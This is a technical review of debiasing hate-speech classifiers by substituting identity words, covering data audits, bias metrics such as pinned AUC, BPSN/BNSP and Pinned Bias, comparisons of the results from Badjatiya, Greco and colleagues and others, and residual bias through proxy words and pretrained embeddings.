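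For strict hate speech labels, a narrower category such as "religious person" is safer than "person". Badjatiya and colleagues give a similar example, replacing "Indian" with a nationality tag in "That Indian guy is an idiot". A reader can still tell that the sentence mentions a protected characteristic, but the classifier can still detect this too.

Replacement can also turn a neutral sentence into an insulting one that keeps its neutral label. Neighbour sets sometimes contain slurs picked up from abusive text, and WordNet returned one for "queer". "My brother is gay" could then become an insult, and the classifier would learn that the slur is harmless. A blocklist catches most of these cases, but a person has to judge the rest. HateCheck includes 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, and labels them non-hateful.

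### Swaps that should change the answer

Replacing one protected group with another can also change the correct label. Garg and colleagues call these cases asymmetric counterfactuals. In their example, people use "That's so gay" as an insult, but not "That's so straight". Comments that rely on a stereotype about one group are asymmetric too, because the stereotype makes no sense when applied to another.

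Garg and colleagues expected fewer of these cases among non-toxic comments, since a comment that uses a stereotype to attack a group is usually toxic already. They note exceptions, such as a harmless mention of "black power" that becomes "white power". During training, they penalized the classifier for scoring the original and swapped versions of a comment differently, but only if the comment was non-toxic. The classifier also learned to treat the groups almost alike in toxic comments, because training made its vectors for the identity words more similar.

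A developer who replaces words can't use this shortcut, because if a script replaced "gay" only in non-toxic comments, every comment that still contained the word would be toxic.

Ignoring asymmetry can make a classifier miss toxic comments. When Garg and colleagues applied their strongest penalty to all comments, their classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One author judged 27 of these, about a third, to be asymmetric, so most of the misses had other causes. The new classifier also correctly labelled 20 comments that the original had got wrong, none of them asymmetric.

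#### Filtering swaps by likelihood

*Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) argues that the group is part of what defines hate speech, so a classifier should be expected to make the same prediction after a swap only if the sentence keeps its meaning. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" should preserve the label, but replacing it with "women" should not.

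Their filter uses GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to calculate how likely each version of the sentence is:

log P(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₀, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the log-probability of a word given the words before it. The filter accepts a swapped sentence x′ only if P(x′) ≥ P(x). If the original scores −42, the version with "Hispanics" −41 and the version with "women" −47, the filter keeps "Hispanics" and rejects "women". The filter relies on stereotypes GPT-2 learned from its training text. Here, those stereotypes help identify which groups people attack in a particular way.

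Human judges agreed with the filter only moderately. Choosing between two possible swaps in each of 250 sentences, they picked the same one as the filter 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The judges had co-written the paper but hadn't seen the sentences before. They did better at guessing which of four groups a sentence had originally named when GPT-2 had rated that group the most likely, and were right 75% of the time. GPT-2's scores therefore seem more useful for spotting stereotypes than for choosing replacements.

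The filter did help in training. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used a penalty like Garg and colleagues' and compared different sets of swaps. On posts from the social network Gab, the classifier with filtered swaps had an F1 score of 73.3, the same as without any swaps. With swaps to the ten group terms nearest in GloVe, the score fell to 68.5. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the scores were 82.0 with the filter and 79.3 with the GloVe neighbours, both above the 78.5 without swaps.

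One weakness is that likelihood also depends on how common a word is. A sentence about a rarely mentioned group starts with a low probability, so a version that names a better-known group may pass the filter even if the new word doesn't fit. Bauer and colleagues found that the filter let through grammatical errors and odd phrases in Dutch, including "coming out as young" in place of "coming out as female".

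### Should a classifier judge only the attack?

Badjatiya and colleagues would reply that characteristics such as religion or gender shouldn't decide whether a sentence is hateful. On this view, a classifier should judge the attack regardless of which group it targets, so a swap that changes the group does no harm.

HateCheck supports keeping the original label when one group is swapped for another in openly abusive sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports that 421 of the 553 HateCheck templates that name a group have the same label for all seven groups covered. "I hate ___" is hateful whether the blank contains Muslims, women or disabled people. Most of the other 132 templates involve slurs or words that double as slurs, and not every group has an equivalent.

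The argument works when a sentence contains an explicit attack and the replacement names another protected group. It fails when the attack depends on a stereotype and, under a strict definition of hate speech, when the replacement is "person". Real comments will probably contain more difficult cases than HateCheck, because it uses short sentences written to have clear labels and excludes those that annotators disagreed about.

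Current language models don't apply the principle consistently either, which matters if a developer wants to use one to check the labels. Wang and Song tested four models, each of which scored at least 95% balanced accuracy on HateCheck. Two of them missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than otherwise identical sentences about other groups. One model, Hy4 Preview, described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech.

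Giving the models HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, didn't reliably close the gap. It also made Hy4 Preview miss more attacks on immigrants, because the definition doesn't mention them by name. All four models also tended to label abuse of individuals, such as "You are human garbage", as hateful, which HateCheck does not. Such a model could easily approve a "hateful" label after "person" has replaced the group, so people should check at least those sentences.

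### A practical audit

The checks that Röttger and colleagues ran on HateCheck are a useful model. Five trained annotators labelled each sentence and could flag it as unrealistic. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the team removed the sentence and every other sentence made from the same template. Twenty-two sentences failed this test, and the team removed 173 in total.

A smaller version would suit a debiased training set:

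1. Read the list of replacements and remove the obvious failures.
2. Draw 200 altered sentences labelled hateful and 200 labelled neutral, because their labels go wrong in different ways. Add a few sentences for any listed word that the sample misses, but leave these out of the error rates.
3. Mix the altered sentences with their originals, hide the labels and ask three people to judge all 800. At 15 seconds each, this takes a person about three and a half hours.
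4. For each altered sentence, record whether the grammar is broken, whether the meaning is clear and whether it still refers to a protected group.
5. Count a label error when most reviewers agree with the label on the original but not on the altered version. Comparing the pair keeps mistakes in the original labels from counting against the replacement.

Four or fewer label errors in a sample of 200 give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. The limit should apply separately to the hateful and neutral samples, because combining them could hide a high error rate in one. The 5% figure is a judgement call. In a dataset like NLPGuard's, with about 6,000 affected comments, up to 300 labels could still be wrong, and a developer with few examples of a particular group may want a stricter limit.

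If either sample has more than four errors, the developer should trace them to particular replacements, remove those replacements throughout the dataset and check a new sample. Rechecking the old sample would only show that the known errors were gone. Scattered grammar mistakes can stay, but the developer should fix any that recur in the same construction.

Repeating the audit also makes it more likely that the text will pass by chance. If the true error rate stays at 5%, one sample of 200 has about a 3% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of three samples passes is about 8%. After two failed rounds of repairs, it makes more sense to stop substituting the words that cause the errors than to keep drawing samples.

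## Measuring whether the retrained classifier is less biased

Once the altered text has passed its audit, the developer trains a new classifier and compares it with the old one. Whether the new classifier appears less biased can depend on the measure. When Badjatiya and colleagues tried neighbour substitution on 50 identity words, bias rose by 25% on one measure and fell by 84% on another. Greco and colleagues used a third measure and found that the method reduced bias, but less than deleting the words did.

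### Ranking comments correctly for every group

ROC-AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful comment a higher score than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The measure doesn't depend on the score at which a website deletes comments.

Dixon and colleagues adapted it to identity words. Their pinned AUC for a word w is the ROC-AUC on a test set made of two equal halves:

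pinned AUC(w) = AUC(s(D_w) + s(D)), where |s(D_w)| = |s(D)|

D_w is the set of test comments that contain w, D is the whole test set and s is a random sample. (Badjatiya and colleagues fill the second half with comments that don't contain w.) The pinned AUC difference adds up the gaps between these results and the ordinary AUC:

pinned AUC difference = Σ |AUC − pinned AUC(w)|, over all listed words w

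Suppose a classifier gives eight comments these scores:

| | Hateful comments | Neutral comments |
|---|---|---|
| With "gay" | 0.95, 0.90 | 0.85, 0.40 |
| Without "gay" | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.20, 0.10 |

Four hateful and four neutral comments make 16 pairs. The classifier ranks 14 of them correctly, so the pinned AUC for "gay" is 0.875. Both errors involve the neutral comment that scored 0.85. If the AUC for the whole test set is 0.95, "gay" adds 0.075 to the total, and a second word with a pinned AUC of 0.97 adds 0.02. Gaps in either direction count, so a word that the classifier handles unusually well also adds to the measured bias.

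The researchers who introduced pinned AUC soon advised against using it on real comments. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) shows that the metric is a weighted average of four simpler AUCs, one for each way of pairing the cells in the table above.

| AUC | Hateful comments | Neutral comments | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | without the word | without the word | 1.0 |
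| Subgroup | with the word | with the word | 1.0 |
| BPSN | without the word | with the word | 0.5 |
| BNSP | with the word | without the word | 1.0 |

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative", where "positive" means hateful, and BNSP is the reverse. In the example, all of the bias is in the BPSN figure, and pinned AUC dilutes it with three perfect scores.

The weights depend on how many pairs each cell supplies. If we remove one of the two neutral comments with "gay" from the example, BPSN supplies two of 12 pairs instead of four of 16, so its weight falls from 25% to 17%. The weighted average then rises from 0.875 to 0.917, even though the classifier and the four AUCs haven't changed. Borkan and colleagues ran this experiment on an early version of Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer. Their test set had 1,514 sentences containing "gay", half of them toxic. They removed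 half of the non-toxic ones at random, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. Pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91.

Real test data usually has this kind of imbalance, since label skew causes the bias. Borkan and colleagues therefore recommend separately reporting the simpler AUCs that most of the same team had proposed in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). A low BPSN AUC means that the classifier confuses harmless mentions of a group with hateful comments about other things, the fault that debiasing by substitution is meant to fix. A low BNSP AUC means that it confuses hateful mentions of the group with harmless comments.

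A high subgroup AUC does not by itself show that a classifier is unbiased. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) points out that a classifier can score every harmless mention of a group far too high and still get a high subgroup AUC, provided it scores the hateful mentions even higher. The classifier in the example scores mentions this way.

Averaging over words can also hide a problem. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) reports each of these AUCs as an average over identity terms. If 49 words have a BPSN AUC of 1.0 and one has 0.5, the average is 0.99. Garg, Masud and colleagues describe a generalized mean from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective:

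M = ((m₁ᵖ + m₂ᵖ + … + mₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With a negative power p, the worst words count for more. At p = −5, the same 50 words give 0.91.

Dixon and colleagues also proposed the false positive equality difference. It compares the share of harmless comments that the classifier wrongly flags overall with the share it wrongly flags among those containing each listed word, then adds up the absolute differences. If the classifier flags 5% of harmless comments overall but 25% of those with "gay" and 4% of those with "straight", the total for these two words is 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21. A matching measure covers hateful comments that the classifier misses. Both measures are easier to explain to a moderation team than an AUC, but their results hold only for the threshold tested.

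### Pinned Bias

Badjatiya and colleagues had different objections to the pinned AUC difference. It requires a balanced set of test sentences for every word on the list, and they thought it ad hoc to compare words against an AUC computed on made-up sentences. Their alternative, Pinned Bias, needs no test sentences. The classifier scores each listed word as a one-word text, and the measure is the average distance of those scores from a reference value φ:

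Pinned Bias = (|p₁ − φ| + |p₂ − φ| + … + |pₙ − φ|) / n

Here pᵢ is the probability of "hateful" for the i-th word. The three forms differ only in φ. For three words that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, they work out like this:

| Form | Reference value φ | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | the words' average score, here 0.6 | (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 3 | 0.20 |
| Symmetric | 0.5 | (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2) / 3 | 0.23 |
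| Asymmetric | 0.5, or the word's own score if that is lower | (0.4 + 0.1 + 0) / 3 | 0.17 |

Badjatiya and colleagues rely mainly on the asymmetric form, because they consider it worse to score a word at 0.7 than at 0.3.

A score of 0.5 is an odd ideal for Wikipedia, where only about a tenth of comments are hateful, so a word with no bearing on the label should score well below 0.5. A classifier that gave every identity word 0.1 would have a symmetric Pinned Bias of 0.4, while one that gave every word 0.5 would get a perfect 0. The asymmetric form doesn't penalize low scores, but it also doesn't measure differences between them. A classifier that gave "gay" 0.49 and "straight" 0.01 would still get a perfect 0.

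A useless classifier can do well on all these measures. If it gives every text a score of 0.3, its mean Pinned Bias, asymmetric Pinned Bias and pinned AUC difference are all 0. Bias scores therefore mean little without an accuracy score.

### Counting influential words

NLPGuard's measure follows from its goal of fairness through unawareness. Greco and colleagues run the retrained classifier on the test comments, rank the words that most influence its toxic predictions and count how many of the top 400 refer to a protected characteristic:

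reliance = (protected words among the top 400) / 400

The ranking and the labelling work in the same way as when NLPGuard draws up its replacement list, with Integrated Gradients and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

An example using the top five words instead of the top 400 shows how the count behaves. Before retraining, the most influential words are "idiot" (0.9), "gay" (0.8), "stupid" (0.7), "Muslim" (0.6) and "hate" (0.5). Two of the five are identity words, so reliance is 40%. After retraining, the top five are "idiot" (0.9), "stupid" (0.7), "hate" (0.5), "trash" (0.4) and "gay" (0.3), and reliance is 20%. "Gay" counts as much as before even though its influence has fallen by more than half, while "Muslim" is no longer counted but could still have an influence of 0.29.

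The count also gives every word equal weight, so a rare plural matters as much as "gay", which affects far more comments. The Identifier's mistakes affect the count too. The Identifier marked more words as protected than either expert did, and if its list includes slurs, a classifier gets a worse score for relying on them, even though they are good evidence of abuse.

This measure and the AUC measures can give different results and both be correct. For example, a classifier could rely heavily on the word "Muslim" and still rank comments about Muslims as accurately as any others.

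### Results on the template test

Badjatiya and colleagues trained their classifiers on two datasets. The Wikipedia dataset had 95,692 comments for training, 32,128 for development and 31,866 for testing. The Twitter dataset had 19,881 tweets for training, 2,452 for development and 2,450 for testing. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along a text to detect short phrases that help classify it. Its input was 100-dimensional GloVe vectors. Simpler classifiers gave similar results. The published figures are averages over ten training runs, with no indication of how much the runs differed.

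They measured pinned AUC on Dixon and colleagues' template test, which has about 77,000 artificial sentences such as "Being lesbian is great" and "Being lesbian is disgusting". Half of the sentences are hateful, so the test largely avoids the imbalance problem that Borkan and colleagues later described. The last column below is the total divided by 50, the number of words on the hand-made list.

| Change to the training data | ROC-AUC | Pinned AUC difference | Average gap per word |
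|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.948 | 2.785 | 0.056 |
| Harmless sentences added | 0.957 | 1.699 | 0.034 |
| Entity labels (PERSON and so on) | 0.945 | 2.893 | 0.058 |
| Part-of-speech labels (NOUN and so on) | 0.958 | 1.053 | 0.021 |
| Embedding neighbours | 0.910 | 3.480 | 0.070 |
| WordNet, level 0 | 0.943 | 2.781 | 0.056 |
| WordNet, level 1 | 0.949 | 2.530 | 0.051 |
| WordNet, level 2 | 0.958 | 1.634 | 0.033 |
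| WordNet, level 3 | 0.954 | 2.068 | 0.041 |
| WordNet, level 4 | 0.951 | 2.390 | 0.048 |
| WordNet, level 5 | 0.954 | 1.992 | 0.040 |
| Centroid placeholder | 0.971 | 0.629 | 0.013 |

Neighbour substitution did worst on both measures. The gaps between words grew by a quarter, and the chance that the classifier ranked a hateful sentence below a harmless one rose from 5.2% to 9.0%.

WordNet at level 0 made no difference, which fits the published replacements, where "gay" only becomes "homosexual" at that level. Level 2 reduced the gaps by 41%, about as much as adding harmless sentences did. But level 2 is the best of six attempts, and the results don't improve or worsen steadily as the level rises. Results also varied widely between runs, so some of level 2's lead over levels 3 and 5 is probably luck.

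### Results on Pinned Bias

The same hand-made list gives different results when the classifier scores the words one at a time. This table covers classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments, with ROC-AUC measured on real test comments.

| Change to the training data | ROC-AUC | Mean form | Symmetric form | Asymmetric form | Average score of the listed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.957 | 0.0806 | 0.1223 | 0.0144 | 0.41 |
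| Harmless sentences added | 0.958 | 0.0491 | 0.1433 | 0.0058 | 0.37 |
| Part-of-speech labels | 0.953 | 0.0251 | 0.0540 | 0.0020 | 0.45 |
| Embedding neighbours | 0.937 | 0.0554 | 0.1120 | 0.0023 | 0.39 |
| WordNet, level 2 | 0.956 | 0.0735 | 0.1182 | 0.0110 | 0.40 |
| WordNet, level 5 | 0.948 | 0.0653 | 0.1084 | 0.0057 | 0.40 |
| Centroid placeholder | 0.955 | 0.0000 | 0.0499 | 0.0000 | 0.45 |

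The last column isn't in the paper, but can be calculated from the two before it. The asymmetric form is the average amount by which scores exceed 0.5, and the symmetric form adds the average amount by which they fall below 0.5, so the average score is 0.5 + 2 × asymmetric − symmetric.

Neighbour substitution now looks like a success, with the asymmetric form down from 0.0144 to 0.0023. It also lowered the asymmetric form on all four of the automatically generated lists:

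| Change to the training data | Twitter, words found by counting | Twitter, words found by scoring | Wikipedia, words found by counting | Wikipedia, words found by scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.437 | 0.255 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| Embedding neighbours | 0.325 | 0.237 | 0.043 | 0.004 |
| WordNet, best of six levels | 0.287 | 0.178 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| Part-of-speech labels | 0.090 | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.000 |
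| Centroid placeholder | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.054 | 0.000 |

The best WordNet level on this measure was 2 for both Twitter lists, 3 and 1 for the two Wikipedia lists, and 5 for the hand-made list. A developer couldn't have known in advance which level to choose.

Neighbour substitution probably does reduce accuracy on Wikipedia. The unaltered classifier's ROC-AUC is reported once for each Wikipedia list, as 0.957, 0.952 and 0.956. Its training doesn't depend on the list, so these figures should differ only by chance, which evidently shifts even averages of ten runs by about 0.005. With neighbour substitution, the scores for the same three lists were 0.937, 0.936 and 0.934, about 0.02 lower each time. On Twitter, substitution didn't lower the score.

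### Why the two tests disagree

Retraining can make a classifier react less to a word by itself but classify sentences containing that word less accurately. Suppose the original classifier scores "gay" at 0.60, "Being gay is great" at 0.55 and "Being gay is disgusting" at 0.90. After retraining, the scores are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.48. The word's contribution to asymmetric Pinned Bias has fallen from 0.10 to 0, but the classifier now scores the friendly sentence higher than the hateful one. The drop in ROC-AUC on the template test suggests that something like this happened with neighbour substitution.

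The 84% reduction in Pinned Bias was also tiny in absolute terms, and one or two words may account for all of it. Before substitution, an average excess of 0.0144 across 50 words added up to 0.72, which two words scoring 0.86 would produce by themselves. Neighbour substitution reduced that total to about 0.12. The average score of the listed words fell only from 0.41 to 0.39.

The classifier was probably biased towards the hand-picked words, even though its Pinned Bias started at only 0.0144. Badjatiya and colleagues took that low value as a sign that it wasn't, but on the template test, the gaps for the same words were large enough for other methods to cut them by more than half. The template test seems more reliable here because it uses sentences, as people do, while Pinned Bias uses single words.

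The three forms of Pinned Bias give conflicting results. For the Twitter words found by counting, neighbour substitution lowered the asymmetric form by a quarter but raised the mean form from 0.017 to 0.132. The mean form was low at first because the original classifier gave nearly all of these words the same bad score, about 0.94. After retraining, the scores averaged 0.82 but varied more. Adding harmless sentences to the Wikipedia data raised the symmetric form from 0.122 to 0.143, because it lowered the words' scores to a more realistic level that was further from 0.5.

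For neighbour substitution, the template test is the better evidence. It uses whole sentences with known labels, and it detects both false positives caused by an identity word and hateful sentences that the classifier misses. But the sentences are short and formulaic, so the size of the effect on real comments could be quite different.

### The centroid's perfect scores

The centroid placeholder's mean Pinned Bias of 0.0000 on the hand-made list is suspiciously good. It means the classifier gave all 50 words the same score, about 0.45 based on the symmetric form. If one word had scored 0.1 higher than the rest, the mean Pinned Bias would have been 0.004.

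A network that received a different vector for each word wouldn't produce an exact zero, so all 50 words must have reached it as the same input. The program apparently replaced them with one shared placeholder before scoring them, whereas the published description computes a separate centroid from each word's neighbours. Badjatiya and colleagues call the centroid's scores unexpectedly low and attribute them to most of the listed words being nouns. An exact zero would require all the words to have the same part-of-speech label, and they can't have, because part-of-speech labels gave 0.0251 on the same list.

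If the words did share one placeholder, their mean Pinned Bias would be 0 whatever the placeholder's vector, even a random one, and their asymmetric score would also be 0 if the placeholder scored below 0.5. The result therefore doesn't show that averaging the neighbours' vectors helps. The centroid also scored 0.0000 on the mean form for one Twitter list but between 0.07 and 0.18 on the other three lists, so the program can't have given the words a shared placeholder every time.

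Sharing a placeholder would also explain much of the success on the template test, because "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great" would become the same text and the classifier would have to score them equally. Part-of-speech labels, which also merge many words, came second. This is a real benefit if the website makes the same replacement in every incoming comment before classifying it. The replacement is then a form of masking, which works because the classifier never sees the identity word.

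The neighbour results might also need reinterpreting. If the program also replaced words in the test sentences with random neighbours, some of the errors came from poor replacements rather than from what the classifier had learned.

### Testing the replacement words too

Badjatiya and colleagues measured bias only on the words they had replaced. Garg, Masud and colleagues suspected that the bias had moved to the replacements. In a different collection of tweets, labelled for racism and sexism, they replaced words with their level-3 WordNet hypernyms, then trained BERTweet, a language model for tweets, on the altered text. Ten words, including "Muslim", "woman" and "Christian", became "being"; five, including "feminist" and "god", became "someone"; and six, including "hate" and "freedom", became "state".

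| Words tested | Pinned Bias before | Pinned Bias after |
|---|---|---|
| 21 original words | 0.027 | 0 |
| 3 replacement words | 0.002 | 0.016 |

Garg, Masud and colleagues conclude that the bias shifted to the new words instead of disappearing. The direction of the shift is clear, but the averages exaggerate its size. When they are multiplied by the number of words, the total for all 24 falls from about 0.57 to 0.05. However, "someone" and "being" occur in many harmless tweets, so a small bias against them could do more harm than a larger one against "comedian". The experiment is a single small case with values close to zero throughout, but it shows that a developer should test the replacements as well as the original words. Testing matters even more for rare neighbours, because they take on nearly all of the original word's skew.

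### NLPGuard's comparison of five strategies

Greco and colleagues tested the substitutions on newer, BERT-based classifiers. They altered the same 159,571 Wikipedia training comments in five ways and trained a classifier on each version. In the table, macro F1 averages the F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic comments, while weighted F1 gives the larger class more weight.

| Change to the training data | Protected words in the top 400 | Of these, among the original 93 | New | Macro F1 | Weighted F1 | AUC |
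|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 (23%) | 93 | – | 0.815 | 0.926 | 0.986 |
| Sentence removal | 37 (9%) | 16 | 21 | 0.816 | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Word removal | 40 (10%) | 21 | 19 | 0.828 | 0.938 | 0.981 |
| One random neighbour | 56 (14%) | 36 | 20 | 0.812 | 0.926 | 0.983 |
| Added copies with neighbours | 80 (20%) | 50 | 30 | 0.783 | 0.908 | 0.981 |
| First-level hypernym | 51 (13%) | 32 | 19 | 0.812 | 0.927 | 0.983 |

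Every method reduced the count, and both kinds of removal reduced it more than any substitution. Removal also produced fewer false alarms. One classifier trained after removal scored the friendly sentence about gay people 0.16 instead of 0.88, and the ones about black people and the marriage bill 0.00. It still scored an openly abusive sentence 0.98. Greco and colleagues show no such examples for the substitutions.

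Some of these differences are too small to interpret. The team trained one classifier per strategy and reports no repeated runs, whereas Badjatiya and colleagues used ten. A later experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. Greco and colleagues repeated both kinds of removal with a word list drawn from company reviews and tested on the same Wikipedia comments. Macro F1 went from 0.816 to 0.824 for sentence removal and from 0.828 to 0.825 for word removal. The gap of 0.003 between the unaltered classifier and two of the substitutions is therefore not meaningful, and neither is the lead of hypernyms over neighbours, 51 words against 56. The fall to 0.783 with added copies is probably real.

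The first row isn't a proper control either, because Greco and colleagues downloaded the unaltered classifier ready-made but trained the other five themselves. They don't report a classifier trained with their own settings on unaltered comments. Some of the fall from 93 protected words could come from the change in settings, as could the small gains in F1 and the small losses in AUC. The five retrained classifiers share the same settings, so the comparison between removal and substitution is more reliable than either method's improvement over the original.

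#### Do replacements introduce new protected words?

Greco and colleagues' explanation is that replacement introduces new protected words. The earlier comparison of the random neighbour with word removal gave this little support. The counts for the other two substitutions provide a further test.

| Compared with word removal | Extra protected words | Original words that persisted | New words |
|---|---|---|---|
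| One random neighbour | 16 | 15 | 1 |
| Added copies with neighbours | 40 | 29 | 11 |
| First-level hypernym | 11 | 11 | 0 |

For the random neighbour and the hypernym, nearly the whole gap comes from words that the original classifier already relied on.

A fairer test accounts for how many places each method freed in the top 400. Word removal pushed out 72 of the original 93 protected words, and 19 new ones came in. Random-neighbour replacement pushed out only 57, but 20 came in. At word removal's rate, about 15 would have come in, so replacement may have introduced about five. The same calculation predicts 16 new words for hypernyms and 11 for added copies, while the actual numbers were 19 and 30. The explanation therefore has some merit for added copies but very little for random neighbours and hypernyms.

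It would do better if "new" meant new to a sentence, because here a listed word that the draw moves into another comment counts as persisting. Greco and colleagues could check this by counting how often each of the 93 words still occurs in the altered training data.

#### The 108,000 added comments

Five copies of each affected comment would have come to about 30,000, not 108,000. Greco and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could have several causes.

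If the program makes five copies for every occurrence of a listed word, 108,000 copies correspond to 21,600 occurrences, or 3.6 per affected comment. That is a high average, but abusive comments on Wikipedia sometimes repeat one insult many times. If the program instead makes every combination of neighbours, a comment with two listed words yields 25 versions and one with three yields 125. The average would then reach 18 copies per affected comment if only about one in five of those comments contained more than one listed word. The two methods may also have matched words differently. Removal matched whole tokens, and a replacement script that also matched parts of words would have altered "blackmail" along with "black".

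The number of added comments affects how to interpret the result. With 108,000 additions, about 40% of the enlarged training set is near-copies of 4% of the original comments. With 30,000, the share would have been 16%. If comments with several listed words also received the most copies, the classifier was trained on dozens of versions of the most abusive comments. The poor result may therefore be due more to this program than to the idea of adding varied copies.

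### Setting up a fairer comparison

A developer can avoid most of these problems by training two sets of classifiers with identical settings, one on the original comments and one on the altered ones. Training ten classifiers in each set would show whether the difference between the sets is larger than the differences within them. The developer should choose the WordNet level or number of neighbours on development data, because the best of six attempts on the test set may have scored highest by luck.

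BPSN and BNSP AUC, calculated separately for each identity word, would show whether the classifier still scores harmless mentions too high and whether it has started scoring hateful ones too low. The test comments should go through the same processing as comments on the live site, so their identity words should stay in place if the site won't replace them before classification.

Real comments are scarce for many groups. At the rates estimated earlier, a test set of 31,866 Wikipedia comments would contain about 159 with "gay" and 19 with "queer". By a standard approximation, a subgroup AUC of 0.90 would have a margin of error of about 0.05 for "gay" and 0.15 for "queer". The average gap on the template test was 0.056 before debiasing, so a test on real comments could barely detect a gap of that size for "gay" and could not detect it for "queer". For rarer words, the developer has to collect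 more labelled comments or use templates instead.

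## Checking for bias that survives the replacement

A classifier that no longer reacts to "gay" or "Muslim" may still treat groups differently because other words in a text can reveal the group. A pretrained model also brings associations from its earlier training text. And unless the website using the classifier also replaces identity words in incoming comments, the classifier's input will still contain them.

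### Proxy words

The best-known experiment on this problem involves jobs instead of toxicity. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to guess the occupation from everything after the first sentence. They did this once with the full text and once after deleting first names and 11 gender words ("he", "she", "Mr", "Ms" and so on). For each occupation y, they calculated the gender gap:

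gap(y) = TPR(women, y) − TPR(men, y)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier assigns to it. With the full text, the simplest classifier recognized 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones, a TPR gap of −16.5 points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier recognized. A recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would therefore find a smaller share of women than the profession has.

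Deleting the gender words narrowed the gaps and hardly changed overall accuracy. However, some gaps stayed large and still followed the existing gender imbalance in occupations. Women tended to do worst in occupations with few women.

| Classifier | Correlation between gap and share of women, full text | Same, gender words deleted | Accuracy at guessing gender after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word occurrences | 0.85 | 0.74 | 65.5% |
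| Averaged word vectors | 0.86 | 0.71 | – |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 68.2% |

For the last column, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained separate classifiers to predict gender, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

The words that most revealed gender were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". Most of these are identity words that a longer list would have caught. "Husband" is a proxy word, because it names a man but usually indicates that the biography is about a woman. The network trained without pronouns also gave more weight to "women" in every occupation than the network trained on the full text did.

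Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) used a much longer list in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*. They took 8,992 letters for applicants to an American anaesthesiology residency programme and replaced every listed male word, such as "father", with its female counterpart. A classifier's macro F1 at guessing the applicant's gender fell from 0.999 to 0.577. They then masked up to 60 nouns, verbs and adjectives that still revealed gender and retrained the classifier. Macro F1 fell only a little further, to 0.55.

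The remaining signal is weaker than Alexander and colleagues suggest. They describe the classifier's 63% accuracy before masking as well above chance, but 69% of the letters are for men, so always guessing "male" would have been more accurate. Random guesses in the same proportions would give a macro F1 of about 0.50. Masking appears far more effective with another model, Llama 2, whose macro F1 dropped from 0.561 to 0.408. However, a classifier that calls every letter male also scores 0.408, so Llama 2 was apparently no longer distinguishing between the letters, while two smaller models still could to some extent.

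The proxy words in these letters would be hard to replace. "Delightful" and "humanitarian" were associated with women, and "humble" and "military" with men. Replacing "military" would remove part of an applicant's career, and De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that deleting every word correlated with gender isn't feasible.

Such tests show that a classifier could use gender, but not that it does. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested for both on 24,000 synthetic job applications. After names, pronouns and titles were removed, classifiers still guessed gender with 75% to 80% accuracy (76% with GloVe), depending on which of nine pretrained embeddings they used.

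Yet removing the gender words made hiring scores much fairer. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys deliberately trained their models on gender-biased scores, then checked how many of the 100 applicants with the highest unbiased scores made each model's top 100. With GloVe and the original text, the model picked 98% of the men and 35% of the women in that group. With the gender words removed, it picked 82% and 61%. The gap shrank from 63 points to 21, even though gender was still fairly easy to guess.

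A developer can run a similar check on a toxicity dataset by training a second classifier to tell whether an altered comment originally contained "Muslim" or "Christian". The comments are chosen so that each word appeared in half of the toxic ones and half of the harmless ones. Neighbour substitution may fail this check. If "Muslim" becomes one of five words and "Christian" one of five others, the second classifier only has to learn the two sets, so the replacements act as proxies for the original words. Replacing both words with a shared hypernym such as "person" avoids this.

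### Associations in the pretrained model

Altering the training data doesn't alter the embedding or language model that the classifier starts from. Researchers have tried to debias embeddings directly, and Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two of the results. Both debiasing methods used the same measure of a word's gender bias:

bias(w) = w · (he − she)

The dot stands for the dot product, the numerator of the cosine formula. One method sets this product to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. The other retrains GloVe so that most of the gender information ends up in one number of each vector, and users can then drop that number.

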